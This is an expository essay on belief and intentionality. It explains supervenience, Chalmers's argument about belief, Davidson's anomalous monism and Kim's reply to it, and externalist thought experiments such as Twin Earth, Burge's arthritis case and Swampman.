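# Belief, supervenience and the naturalisation of intentionality

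## What are intentional states, and what is supervenience?

Intentionality is the property of being about something, or representing it. Beliefs about the weather, hopes about an election and memories of a holiday all have it. The modern use of the term comes from the philosopher Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1874 that every mental phenomenon has "direction toward an object" and that no physical phenomenon has anything like it. If Brentano was right about physical phenomena, it is hard to see how a brain, which is a physical object, could have beliefs.

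Some philosophers hold that the physical facts, or the way a system works, determine what it believes, and they try to explain aboutness from the outside, in terms of causes, biological functions and behaviour. Others think that conscious experience gives thought its aboutness, so an outside account would leave out the most important part. Both camps use the same few technical terms.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, the word "intentionality" comes from the Latin *tendere* and is based on the image of a mind aimed at things as an archer aims a bow. It has no special connection with intending to do something, since an intention is just one of many intentional states.

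### Believing that it is raining

Suppose Maya hears drumming on the roof and comes to believe that it is raining. Her belief represents the weather as being a certain way, and its content is what it represents, namely that it is raining. She could take other attitudes to the same content, such as hoping or doubting that it is raining. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, because each relates a thinker to a proposition, which is roughly whatever a sentence expresses. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) describes belief as the attitude of regarding something as true.

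Belief and desire differ in whether the mind or the world has to change when the two don't match. Elizabeth Anscombe's example was a shopping list. A shopper uses the list as instructions, so if the items in the bag don't match it, the shopper has made a mistake. If a detective follows the shopper and writes down what goes into the bag, a mismatch means the detective has to correct the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list. If Maya believes that it is raining when the sky is clear, her belief is mistaken and has to change.

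This possibility of error makes aboutness an odd relation. Cleopatra cannot kiss Caesar unless both of them exist, but people admire Sherlock Holmes, and Maya can believe that a shower is falling when the noise on the roof comes from a neighbour's hose. Beliefs about the same thing can also differ in content. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus, but someone who does not know this may believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is.

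A few minutes later Maya is on the phone about something else. She still believes that it is raining, and would say so if asked, but she is no longer thinking it. Earlier she had an occurrent thought, which is a thought someone is having at the time. Now she has a standing belief, which she holds even when it is not in her mind. Mandelbaum and Ballarini add tacit beliefs, which are claims a person has never considered but would accept at once, such as that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States. Experience can plausibly accompany an occurrent thought, but it is much less clear what experience has to do with a belief that Maya still holds while asleep.

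### What a state does and what it is like

A state's functional role consists of its typical causes, its typical effects and its interactions with other states. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) sketches the role of the belief that it is raining. Rain tends to produce the belief, which leads to behaviour that would be appropriate if it were raining and combines with other beliefs and desires in reasoning. The role must include these interactions because no single piece of behaviour always accompanies the belief. Whether Maya takes an umbrella, for example, depends on whether she minds getting wet.

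All this describes what the belief does. What it is like to be in a state is a separate matter, which philosophers call the state's phenomenal character, or its qualia. Hearing the drumming and having a toothache both have a phenomenal character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) contrasts a person's feeling of falling, which is like something for that person, with a leaf's fall from a branch, which is not like anything for the leaf. Whether thoughts have a phenomenal character is harder to settle. Chalmers finds that thinking of a lion is a subtly different experience from thinking of the Eiffel Tower. The philosopher Christopher Hill accepts that people call being struck by a thought an "experience", but maintains that only sensations are experiences in the phenomenal sense.

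Chalmers distinguishes the phenomenal concept of mind, which defines a mental state by how it feels, from the psychological concept, which defines it by its role in causing or explaining behaviour. As a first approximation, he puts the phenomenal on the first-person side of the mind and the psychological on the third-person side. The word "pain" covers both an unpleasant feeling and the state that injury tends to produce and that makes a creature pull away. People conflate the two because they usually occur together, but explaining how injury leads to withdrawal does not yet explain why it hurts.

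Chalmers points out that people could make sense of Freud's unconscious beliefs, and takes this as evidence that they already thought of belief in terms of what it does. That seems right about the concept of belief, but it does not settle whether a creature with no experience at all could believe anything.

### A picture and its dots

Supervenience is a relation in which facts of one kind depend on facts of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) introduces it with an example from the philosopher David Lewis, a dot-matrix picture in which each point of a grid either has a dot or does not. The picture as a whole may be symmetrical or cluttered, and nobody can change these properties without adding or removing a dot. But the dots can change while the picture stays symmetrical, because many different arrangements of dots are symmetrical.

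In general, B-facts supervene on A-facts when there can be no difference in B without a difference in A. In the picture, the A-facts concern the dots and the B-facts concern the overall look. Donald Davidson brought the term into the philosophy of mind in 1970, suggesting that no two events could be alike in all physical respects and differ in some mental respect. If he was right, Maya could not lose her belief without something physical changing. Because the definition says there "can" be no difference, two sets of properties that merely happen to go together at some time and place do not meet it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* stresses.

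Jaegwon Kim, who did much of the work of sorting out the varieties, gave a formula for what he called strong supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) prints it with the letters the other way round; with B depending on A, it is:

□∀x ∀F∈B [Fx → ∃G∈A (Gx & □∀y (Gy → Fy))]

The box means "necessarily", ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one". So, necessarily, anything that has a property F from the B-family also has some property G from the A-family such that, necessarily, everything with G has F. Let F be believing that it is raining. If Maya has this belief, the formula implies that she also has some physical property G, no doubt an enormously complicated one, such that anything with G, in any possible circumstances, believes that it is raining.

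Without the inner box, the formula expresses only weak supervenience. The link between G and F holds within each possible world (a complete way the universe might have been) but may differ between worlds. For example, two people in the same world who have asserted exactly the same propositions cannot differ in whether they have ever asserted a truth, but two such people in different worlds can, because a proposition may be true in one world and false in another. Weak supervenience is a poor basis for the claim that physical facts fix belief, because it allows a physical duplicate of Maya in another world to believe something else, or nothing.

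Kim also stated strong supervenience as a comparison, on which any two possible individuals alike in all their A-properties are alike in all their B-properties. He first thought this equivalent to his formula, but it is not quite. Suppose the A-family contains only the property of being a dog, and the B-family only the property of not being a dog. Any two things alike in the first respect are alike in the second, so the comparison holds. But a cat has the B-property without having any A-property to guarantee it, so the formula fails. The two are equivalent if the A-family also includes the negations of its members, their combinations, and properties built from them with "every" and "some". Philosophers often make this substantive assumption.

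### Individuals, worlds and laws

Kim's formula compares individuals, which is the wrong comparison for some properties. In *Supervenience*, Bennett (2025) gives the example of a US dollar bill. The shapes on the bill supervene on the arrangement of its ink, but being a dollar does not, because a perfect counterfeit has the same ink in the same places but was printed by the wrong people. Being a dollar may still supervene globally, which means that no two entire worlds could be alike in all their A-facts and differ in who has real dollars. Individual supervenience, which Chalmers calls local, implies global supervenience, but a property can supervene globally without supervening on the thing's own make-up. Belief could be like the dollar in this respect if some content is wide, meaning that it depends on the thinker's surroundings as well as on the internal state that fixes narrow content.

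Supervenience claims also vary in strength. B-facts supervene logically on A-facts when the A-facts entail the B-facts, so that A without B is inconceivable. Chalmers gives life as an example. If a world contains a living kangaroo, a copy of that world with all the same particles and physical laws contains one too. We cannot coherently imagine the particles doing all the same things without the animal being alive.

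One mole of an ideal gas obeys the law pV = KT, where p is pressure, V is volume, T is temperature and K is a constant. Two such samples with the same temperature and volume must have the same pressure, but only because of the laws of nature. A universe with a larger K is conceivable, and there the same temperature and volume would go with a higher pressure. Chalmers calls this law-dependent relation natural supervenience. In an image he borrows from Saul Kripke, a God who has made all the particles has thereby made the kangaroo, but a God who has set the temperature and volume of a gas must still lay down a law to fix its pressure.

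Nearly everyone, including dualists, accepts that the mental supervenes on the physical at least as a matter of natural law. They disagree about whether any stronger form of supervenience holds. The usual test case is the zombie, a hypothetical physical duplicate of a person that has no conscious experience. Chalmers thinks zombies are conceivable and concludes that experience supervenes only naturally, but he argues that almost everything else, perhaps including belief, supervenes logically.

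Chalmers first has to repair the definition. A world physically just like ours might also contain angels made of ectoplasm, with beliefs of their own. The two worlds would then differ in what their inhabitants believe, so belief would fail to supervene on the physical, for a reason that has nothing to do with Maya. Chalmers therefore treats supervenience as a thesis about our own world, namely that the physical facts here guarantee the beliefs that people have here. Extra believers in another world do not count against it.

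### Realisers and functional organisation

The realiser of a mental state is the physical or functional state in virtue of which a creature has it. In Maya's case this is presumably a condition of her neurons. On the most common reading, which comes from functionalism (the view that a mental state's functional role makes it the state it is), a neural state realises pain by having the causes and effects that make up pain's role. This reading doesn't require realisers to be neural. If a creature with a very different body has another state with the same role, pain has two realisers, and philosophers call this multiple realisation.

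This possibility separates the claim that belief supervenes on the physical from the claim that it supervenes on functional organisation. If belief supervenes on the physical, a particle-for-particle copy of Maya in a matching environment believes that it is raining. This leaves open whether a silicon creature with Maya's functional organisation believes it, because the creature differs from her physically. Such a creature's inner states affect one another, and respond to the surroundings, in the same pattern as hers. If belief supervenes on functional organisation, the silicon creature believes that it is raining too.

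The functional claim is stronger than the physical one. The physical facts, including the laws, fix how the parts of a thing affect one another, so functional organisation supervenes on the physical. Supervenience is transitive, so whatever supervenes on functional organisation also supervenes on the physical. The converse does not hold, so someone who thinks that belief needs living tissue, or experience that silicon could not support, can consistently accept physical supervenience and reject functional supervenience.

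### What supervenience leaves open

Even the strongest supervenience claim concerns only how facts vary together, and does not establish that the properties involved are identical. Being symmetrical, for example, is not the same property as having the dots in these particular places, since other arrangements are symmetrical too. Similarly, if beliefs have many realisers, believing that it is raining is not identical with being in any one of the states that realise it. Supervenience also does not supply a definition. A person could be certain that no physical duplicate of Maya differs from her in belief and still not know how to complete the sentence "to believe that it is raining is to..." in physical terms.

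A more serious problem is that supervenience does not by itself explain anything. Bennett observes that the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether someone called Sara is wearing a black T-shirt. Arithmetic cannot vary at all, so it cannot vary without a change of T-shirt, but the T-shirt does not explain it. A circle's area and radius supervene on each other, though they cannot each determine the other. Simon Blackburn, whom Bennett quotes, called supervenience "usually quite uninteresting by itself"; he thought the interesting question was why it holds.

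Some dualists can accept even the necessary version of supervenience. Necessitation dualists hold that mental facts are distinct from physical facts but follow from them in every possible world. One reply, based on a principle that goes back to David Hume, is that distinct things cannot be necessarily connected, but that principle is controversial. Most physicalists have instead conceded that supervenience is too weak to state their view.

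### Naturalising intentionality

To naturalise intentionality is to explain it entirely in terms that do not presuppose meaning or mind. A successful account would complete the sentence "Maya's state represents that it is raining because..." with conditions about things such as causes, biological functions and behaviour. It would also have to give the state the right content. In *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, Crane (1998) describes the natural model as the sense in which smoke means fire. But Maya's belief still represents rain when the noise she heard was only a hose, and Crane reports that such misrepresentation has caused great difficulty for causal theories.

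Another problem is that belief is more fine-grained than indication. A galvanometer that indicates a current also indicates a voltage difference, because a law connects the two. But a student can believe that a current is flowing without having any belief about voltage. An account that solved both problems would go beyond supervenience by explaining why the physical facts fix content, if they do.

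Some philosophers suspect that any such account would capture only one kind of aboutness. Third-person intentionality is aboutness as an observer ascribes it, based on behaviour, causes, functions and surroundings. For example, a neighbour sees Maya reach for an umbrella and concludes that she believes it is raining. First-person intentionality is aboutness as the thinker has it, available to her without inference. Maya can tell that her thought is about rain without watching herself reach for the umbrella.

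## Could two physically identical worlds differ in what people believe?

If another world had exactly the same particles as ours, in the same places throughout its history and under the same physical laws, it would contain a copy of Maya who hears the same drumming on a copy of her roof. Most people are inclined to say that the copy must believe that it is raining. Kim writes in *Psychophysical Supervenience* that your replica would share your beliefs, memories, hopes and despairs.

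Comparing whole worlds gives Maya and her copy physically identical surroundings, so we can set aside whether content depends on surroundings. Their beliefs still differ trivially, because they are about rain on different roofs. Chalmers ignores differences of this kind and holds that the two worlds could differ in belief in a more interesting way only if they also differed in conscious experience.

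### Chalmers's argument

The argument in *The Conscious Mind* has five steps:

1. No conceivable world is physically and phenomenally identical to ours but different in the contents of people's thoughts.
2. So the physical facts and the facts about experience together entail the facts about content.
3. Apart from anything that experience contributes, intentional properties are a "third-person construct" that people use to explain behaviour. A philosopher should therefore be able to analyse them in terms of causal connections to behaviour and surroundings.
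4. The physical facts entail the facts about those causal connections.
5. So if the physical facts alone do not entail what people believe, that is only because they do not entail what people experience.

Chalmers concludes that there is "no separate ontological problem of intentionality". He thinks that nearly all facts, such as a kangaroo's being alive, follow from the physical facts, and that experience is the main exception. On his view, belief consists only of a part that follows from the physical facts and perhaps a part that is experience.

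Chalmers supports the opening premise by asking whether anyone could match him in functional organisation, experience and relations to the environment but believe something else. He finds "not enough room in conceptual space" for such a person. He also divides everything about belief that needs explaining into two groups, according to how we know of it. We observe other people's behaviour and their relations to their surroundings from the outside, and each of us knows from the inside what believing is like, including the way our concepts seem to reach out to the world. He finds nothing outside these two groups, and so nothing that would require a further ingredient of belief to explain it.

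He thinks considerations about knowledge support the same conclusion. If biological facts could vary while the physical facts stayed the same, no external evidence could tell us which biological facts hold in our world, since all such evidence reaches us through physical things. But we learn biological facts from external evidence all the time. Similarly, if the content of Maya's beliefs could vary independently of both her physical state and her experience, neither her neighbour's observations nor her own experience would reveal whether she believed it was raining or snowing.

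Step 5 follows from the opening premise alone. If two worlds are physically alike but differ in belief, then by that premise they must also differ in experience, so the physical facts do not fix experience either. The claim about a third-person construct implies that the physical facts by themselves do fix something very like belief. It also helps Chalmers justify calling belief's failure to supervene "derivative". The opening premise is not enough for that, because it shows only that a difference in belief would always come with a difference in experience, and facts can vary together without one explaining the other.

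### Belief with and without experience

Chalmers leaves open whether a believer has to be conscious. On what he calls the deflationary concept of belief, it is enough to be in the right functional state, perhaps with the right relations to the environment. On the inflationary concept, belief also requires experience. He uses "pseudobelief" for what is left of an inflationary belief when the experience is removed. A creature with the pseudobelief that it is raining looks for an umbrella and expects wet pavements, whether or not it has any experiences.

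Chalmers thinks pseudobelief could explain most of what belief explains. That seems right for behaviour. We can explain why Maya took an umbrella without saying what her belief felt like.

On a weak version of the inflationary requirement, a creature must be capable of some conscious experience to believe anything, while on a strong version, each belief requires a particular sort of experience. Chalmers finds the strong version more plausible for beliefs about one's own experiences, and perhaps for the belief that something is red, than for his belief that Don Bradman is the greatest cricketer of all time. He thinks he could have had that belief along with a very different experience. The belief's connection to Bradman and its role in his thinking seem to matter more than the experience.

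Physically identical worlds can differ in what people believe if we use the inflationary concept of belief and experience can vary while the physical facts stay fixed. They cannot differ if we use the deflationary concept. On the inflationary concept, a zombie copy of Maya would have only a pseudobelief about the rain. Another physical copy might be conscious but see red things the way Maya sees green things. By the weak test, her beliefs match Maya's. But if believing that a tomato is red requires the kind of experience Maya has, the copy lacks Maya's belief about the tomato, though they still agree about Bradman. Chalmers holds that none of this could happen in a world with our natural laws, because those laws tie experience to the physical facts.

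He says it does not matter much for his purposes which concept is the "true" one. The dispute looks partly verbal, since everyone can agree that the zombie has a pseudobelief and no experience, and still argue about the word "belief". But it is not entirely verbal. John Searle holds that the content of a belief depends on consciousness. If he is right, the zombie's state does not represent rain, and an observer can only treat it as if it did.

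### Does the conceivability premise assume too much?

When Chalmers sorts the evidence about belief, he counts Maya's awareness of what she is thinking as part of her experience. Someone who thinks that content is a further feature of the mind could object. If Maya's experience includes her grasp that her thought is about rain, then any world with the same experiences automatically contains the same occurrent thoughts. The premise is then nearly trivial, because content is already among the facts that Chalmers holds fixed. If her experience includes only things like images, inner speech and feelings, the premise is a substantial claim, but Chalmers has given little reason to accept it to an opponent who thinks that grasping a content goes beyond these.

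So the premise is not neutral. Still, the objection does not supply a counterexample, and it is hard to see what one would look like. With a zombie, we can at least say what is supposed to be missing. But if Maya's copy had the same history, reached for the same umbrella, heard the same words in her head and felt the same annoyance, yet believed that it was snowing, we could not say what that belief consisted in. This is some evidence for the premise. It isn't conclusive, since Chalmers himself accepts that some possible situations may be too complex for people to conceive, which is why he appeals to what a superbeing could conceive.

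Chalmers also makes his conclusion conditional on people having intentional properties at all. Two worlds cannot differ in belief if nobody in either has a belief with determinate content. He mentions Kripke's argument, based on Wittgenstein, that physical and phenomenal facts do not settle what anyone means. He calls the argument controversial, but says that even if it succeeds, it would show that content is indeterminate rather than a further fact about the world.

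He treats morality in much the same way. He finds it inconceivable that a world could match ours in every natural respect but differ morally, so he thinks that either natural and moral facts are connected a priori or some form of antirealism is true, on which there are no objective moral facts. He thinks antirealism is an option because we are not compelled to accept moral facts as we are compelled to accept that we have experiences. Antirealism about belief is harder to accept. If Maya denied that she thinks it is raining, her denial would itself seem to be a thought with a content.

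### Must the entailment be a priori?

Chalmers holds that someone who knew all the physical facts, and had the relevant concepts, could in principle work out the other facts by reasoning alone, except those that depend on experience or on the reasoner's own location. He imagines a being that builds a mental simulation of the whole world and watches it. The being sees a device keeping falling drops of water off a man's head, and notes that the device folds and came from a factory that makes others like it. The being can conclude that the man is carrying an umbrella without having a definition of "umbrella", as long as it can apply the concept. On the deflationary concept of belief, it should also be able to work out what the man believes.

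A physicalist might accept that the physical facts necessitate beliefs but deny that anyone could discover this by reasoning alone. The usual example is water, which Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued is necessarily H₂O, although chemists had to find this out by experiment. Chalmers replies that the example does not help the physicalist. Roughly speaking, we use "water" for the clear, drinkable liquid in our environment, and we know this without any chemistry. Someone who knew all the physical facts, including which liquid fills the lakes around her, could therefore work out that water is H₂O, so the step from the complete physical facts to the facts about water is a priori even though "water is H₂O" is not.

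Not all physicalists accept this account of water. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued in 1999 that the step also relies on judgements about which theory is simplest, and that these are not a priori. Other physicalists accept a stronger kind of necessity, on which some worlds that we conceive of without error are still impossible. Chalmers sees no good reason to believe in it. He quotes Frank Jackson's objection that the physical story about an amoeba and its environment is the whole story about the amoeba, and that, according to physicalists, people differ from amoebae essentially in complexity. Jackson asks where in evolution, or in the growth of an embryo, we are supposed to find the first important fact that nobody could deduce.

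Physicalists can deny that physical facts a priori entail facts about belief, but they then need to explain why the deduction fails. The long history of failed attempts to define belief in non-mental terms may suggest an explanation.

### Chisholm's irreducibility thesis

In the 1950s the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm turned Brentano's claim about mental phenomena into a claim about language. The sentence "Maya believes that it is raining" implies neither that it is raining nor that it isn't. Replacing one name for a planet with another name for the same planet can also turn a true sentence about what someone believes into a false one. Chisholm held that describing belief requires sentences with these peculiarities, while describing anything non-psychological does not.

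The peculiarities themselves prove little. "It is possible that it is raining" also leaves open whether it is raining, and it is not about anybody's mind. Chisholm gets better support from the failure of attempts to define belief in terms of behaviour. Davidson gives an example in *Mental Events*. Suppose we say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he answers "Yes" when someone asks him. This works only if he understands English and produces the sound intentionally, in response to what the question means. However many conditions we add, we need another, and it always contains a mental word such as "notices" or "understands". Davidson thinks there is "system in the failures", because beliefs and desires lead to behaviour only in combination with further beliefs and desires, without limit.

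On this version of the irreducibility thesis, even careful definitions of belief fail, because what any one belief does depends on the rest of the person's mind, and nobody can say what it does without mentioning the rest.

This circularity problem has a partial answer. A stapler is a device for delivering staples, and a staple is arguably, in part, something that staplers deliver. Chalmers observes that we can escape such circles by characterising all their terms together, so long as something outside the circle anchors them. Lewis tried to do this for the mind. But even if every such attempt failed, it would not follow that physically identical worlds could differ in belief. Nobody has a perfect definition of a table, yet the arrangement of particles still determines where the tables are. Quine thought that intentional language was irreducible and took this as a reason to keep it out of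 serious science. Davidson wanted to keep the language while holding that the mental depends on the physical.

### Davidson on dependence without laws

Davidson begins with three principles that many philosophers have thought inconsistent. The first is that at least some mental events cause physical events or result from them. For instance, perceptions, calculations and decisions played a part in the sinking of the *Bismarck*. The second is that whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers both. The third is that there are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events.

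Suppose Maya's noticing the drumming causes her hand to move towards the umbrella. There must be a strict law that covers these events, yet there are no strict laws about noticing. Davidson resolves this by arguing that one event causes another however we describe them, but a law covers events only under certain descriptions. The law that covers Maya's noticing must therefore describe it in other terms. He argues that these terms must be physical, because things outside the mind affect it too much for psychology to have strict laws of its own. So the noticing has a physical description, which makes it a physical event.

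Davidson calls this position anomalous monism. It is monist because the mental events in question are physical events, and anomalous because no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, most earlier philosophers who identified mental events with physical ones thought they needed evidence of laws connecting the two, but Davidson's argument depends on there being no such laws.

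Davidson's reason for denying psychophysical laws concerns how we attribute beliefs, which he compares with measuring length. If *a* is longer than *b*, and *b* is longer than *c*, then *a* is longer than *c*. If someone's measurements seemed to violate this rule, we would suspect the test or doubt that the objects were rigid, because without the rule we could not assign lengths at all. Attributing beliefs also requires a background assumption, in this case rationality. We can make sense of a belief only as it fits with a person's other beliefs, desires and intentions, and we must be ready to revise the whole pattern of attributions as we learn more.

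Someone might propose a law that anyone in a certain brain state believes that it is raining. If we found a person in that state whose words and actions made far better sense if she thought it was dry, we as interpreters would have to give up the law. It might still be a useful rule of thumb, but we could not make it strict while still talking about belief.

Davidson nevertheless says that mental characteristics supervene on physical ones. He draws an analogy with truth in a consistent formal language L that can express some mathematics and describe its own syntax. We can pick out each true sentence of L by its syntax, but Alfred Tarski proved that no syntactic predicate of L applies to all the true sentences and to no others. In the same way, Davidson says, we can pick out each mental event in physical terms, although no physical predicate matches a mental one as a matter of law. He warns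 against pressing the analogy, since a physical predicate might happen to apply to exactly the events with some mental property. But he denies that we could ever have good reason to treat such a match as a strict law.

Davidson adds that someone who knew the entire physical history of the world would not necessarily be able to explain even one mental event described in mental terms. Chalmers's being, which watches a simulation of the world and works out what is in it, could interpret the people it watches as we interpret one another, without using psychophysical laws, so it may not be the direct counterexample it seems to be. The main disagreement is over whether the being would reach a single answer, because Davidson thinks several interpretations may be equally acceptable, with no objective grounds for choosing between them.

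### Kim's reply

Davidson did not say whether he meant weak or strong supervenience. McLaughlin (2015), in *A dilemma for anomalous monism*, reports that Kim is often credited with a dilemma on this point. If Davidson meant weak supervenience, the link between the physical and the mental could differ from world to world, so he did not say how the mental depends on the physical. If he meant strong supervenience, some physical property of Maya's guarantees her belief in every possible world, which looks very much like a psychophysical law.

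In *The myth of non-reductive materialism* (1989), Kim argued that supervenience is either weak or reductive. If we join with "or" every physical condition that is sufficient for believing that it is raining, we get a physical property that necessarily goes with the belief, which may seem to be all a reductionist needs. Marras (1993), in *Psychophysical supervenience and nonreductive materialism*, argued instead that even strong supervenience does not make mental properties reducible, either in explanation or in what they are. He seems to be right at least about explanation, because a list, perhaps infinite, of every possible physical realiser would not help anybody understand what the realisers have in common.

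Davidson can also answer the charge that he is committed to laws. The physical property that guarantees Maya's belief may include every physical detail of her and her surroundings. A generalisation from that property to her belief has no exceptions, but Davidson counts a statement as lawlike only if its instances support it. Only an exact duplicate of Maya and her surroundings would be another instance, so nobody could confirm the generalisation by looking at further cases. His analogy with truth also holds. If L is a language of arithmetic, its true sentences could not have been false, so syntax fixes truth in every possible world, but Tarski's result still applies.

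McLaughlin also concludes that the dilemma is false, but then states a related dilemma that he considers serious and unresolved. If the answer just given on Davidson's behalf works, Kim is right that strong supervenience brings necessary connections, and Davidson can accept them. But Davidson then has to explain why they hold, and he has already rejected the two most obvious explanations, a strict law and a definition.

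### Horgan's demand for an explanation

Terence Horgan holds, as a general test for materialism, that materialists must explain why the mental supervenes on the physical, in terms that a materialist can accept. The history of supervenience shows why he thinks an explanation is needed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the concept, though not the word, to the moral philosopher G. E. Moore in 1922. Moore thought that natural properties fix what is good, but that goodness is not itself a natural property. In *Psychophysical Supervenience* Kim draws the parallel that, if Moore was consistent, someone could accept psychophysical supervenience and still reject physicalism. If materialists treat the dependence as a brute fact, an opponent who believes in irreducible mental properties could say the same.

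Thomas Polger replies in *Physicalism and Moorean Supervenience* that supervenience of Moore's kind does not by itself rule out physicalism. Even if he is right, a relation that both physicalists and their opponents can accept is not evidence for either side, so physicalists still have a reason to look for the explanation Horgan wants.

Chalmers thinks he can explain supervenience wherever it is logical. We analyse the concept, usually in terms of structure or function, and see that whatever satisfies the analysis in one world also satisfies it in any physically identical world. No further fact about supervenience then needs explaining. Where supervenience is only natural, as he thinks it is for experience, we explain it by laws of nature, and explanation has to stop at the fundamental laws. On this account, the deflationary concept of belief meets Horgan's demand for an explanation of supervenience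 if someone can produce the analysis. Chalmers admits that no existing analysis is entirely compelling, but hopes that a more sophisticated one will succeed.

Davidson cannot answer in this way, but his account of interpretation suggests another answer. Physically identical worlds would give interpreters the same evidence, so the same interpretations would be best in both. If having a belief is just a matter of what the best interpretation attributes to you, then Maya and her copy must believe the same things, and no psychophysical law is needed to explain why. But this explanation relies on the ideas of rationality and interpretation, which presuppose a good deal about minds, so it would explain why belief supervenes on the physical without naturalising belief.

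## Does what someone believes depend on the world outside the head?

When we copy the whole physical world, we copy Maya's surroundings too. Suppose instead that we copy only Maya, down to the last particle, and put the copy somewhere else. Internalists hold that belief supervenes on the thinker's internal state, so they think the copy must still share Maya's beliefs. Externalists think that some beliefs also depend on what is, or was, around the thinker. Two thought experiments from the 1970s persuaded most philosophers that externalists are right about at least many ordinary beliefs.

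### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines a distant planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like ours. People there speak English, and some of them have exact doubles here. But the liquid they call "water" has a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, instead of H₂O. It tastes like water, quenches thirst, fills the lakes and falls as rain.

Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" meant the same on both planets, but after analysing the liquid they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ. Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the relevant chemistry. Oscar, on Earth, and his double, Twin Oscar, have the same feelings, and the same words run through their heads. Yet Oscar's word "water" applies to H₂O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ, as the word does for speakers on each planet two centuries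 later. So what goes on inside speakers does not settle what their words apply to.

Putnam argues that the word "water" did not apply to XYZ even in 1750, against the objection that it then applied to both liquids and chemists later narrowed its meaning. He describes how we would teach someone the word. We point to a glass and say "this is water", and we mean that anything else is water if it is the same liquid as this (assuming that the glass contains what people around here usually call "water"). Finding out whether two liquids are the same can take a great deal of investigation. So an English speaker in 1750 who called a sample of XYZ "water" would have been making a mistake, though nobody could have corrected it at the time.

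Putnam also used himself as an example. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and he admitted that his concepts of the two were exactly alike, but his word "elm" still applied to elms. If people on Twin Earth had swapped the two words, his double there would have meant beeches by "elm". This example avoids a small flaw in the story about water. Human bodies contain a lot of H₂O, so Oscar and Twin Oscar can't be perfect duplicates.

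Davidson extends this argument from words to beliefs. If people can usually express their thoughts correctly in words, and the meanings of those words depend partly on things outside the head, then so do the thoughts. So Oscar believes that water is wet, while Twin Oscar believes that XYZ, or "twin water", is wet.

### Burge's arthritis case

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argues in three steps. The first describes a man who has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He believes that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom. He also believes it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, he is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else could be wrong with his thigh.

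Burge then imagines the same man in a community that uses the word "arthritis" differently. His body goes through the same physical events, he hears and utters the same sounds, and his pains, mental images and inner speech are the same. But the doctors and dictionary writers around him also apply the word to other ailments, including ones that can affect the thigh.

In the last step, Burge concludes that the man in this second situation has no beliefs about arthritis, since he has no word that means arthritis and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a belief about a different condition, which philosophers often call "twarthritis", and this belief may well be true.

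Here the only change in the man's surroundings is how other people use a word, and no strange substance is involved. Burge also keeps the man's experiences the same, apart from what they are about, so the internal physical facts and his experiences together would not determine what he believes.

An internalist could reply that the man never shared his doctor's concept. Perhaps he always used "arthritis" for some condition of joints and limbs, and had a true belief about that condition in both situations. Burge accepts, in a passage that Davidson quotes, that his argument works only if people can have a belief while only partly understanding a notion in it. The man's conversation with his doctor supports Burge on this. If the man had a private concept, he should have answered that he and the doctor were using the word differently. Instead, he accepted that he had been wrong about arthritis,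 as most of us would.

### Which supervenience claims fail?

If Putnam and Burge are right, belief does not supervene on the thinker's internal physical state. It does not supervene on internal functional organisation either, since Oscar's inner states affect one another in the same pattern as Twin Oscar's. Putnam puts Twin Earth in our galaxy, so Oscar and Twin Oscar belong to the same possible world, and even weak supervenience on the internal state fails. Burge compares a man's actual life with one he might have led, so his example as it stands counts only against strong supervenience. He could extend it to count against weak supervenience too by putting the other community on a distant planet.

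Neither case is a counterexample to global supervenience on the physical. A planet with XYZ in its lakes is physically different from ours, and doctors who use "arthritis" differently make different sounds and write different things in their books.

Strong supervenience can also be defended if the physical properties on which belief depends include relations to the environment. No internal property of Oscar's guarantees that he believes that water is wet, but a property that includes his past dealings with H₂O might. Similarly, a piece of paper is a dollar bill only if it came from the right printers.

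The comparison also helps with the question of where beliefs are. A genuine dollar is in your wallet, even though part of what makes it genuine happened elsewhere. Davidson similarly thinks a belief can be a state of the body, and so inside the person, even though we identify it partly by its outside causes. According to the review *Foundations of Mind*, Burge thought Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head" was misleading for much the same reason.

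### Swampman

In Davidson's story, the surroundings stay the same and only the past differs. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English and moves into his house, where it seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell it from Davidson.

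Davidson says that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never met them. It means nothing by "house", because it never learned the word in a setting that could have given the word meaning. He concludes that it has no thoughts at all. He does not object to artificial thinkers as such, and says that Swampman "simply needs time in which to acquire a causal history".

If this is right, even the thinker's internal state and present surroundings together do not determine what the thinker believes. Global supervenience still holds, provided we count two worlds as physically identical only if their whole histories match.

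Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, agrees that Swampman does not think, but her main reason is that it has no evolutionary history. Natural selection shaped no part of its brain for forming beliefs, so there is no correct or incorrect way for it to use its brain. She says that if its brain would make good soup for a cannibal, making soup is as much its function as thinking. Biological-function theories of content develop this idea.

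Millikan takes seriously the suspicion that the dispute is only about the word "thought". A man who thinks of his wife normally has human ancestors, a past that involves her, a brain wired in a certain way, and dispositions to respond to her. These nearly always go together, so we may have no settled way to describe a case where one is missing. She answers that the dispute is about which things a science can generalise over. Biologists can learn about all frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of the same genes and selection keeps the species stable. We could learn from Swampman that Davidson speaks French with an accent, since the two have the same inner constitution. But nothing connects Swampman with the rest of us except that it happens to match one human being, so human psychology does not apply to it.

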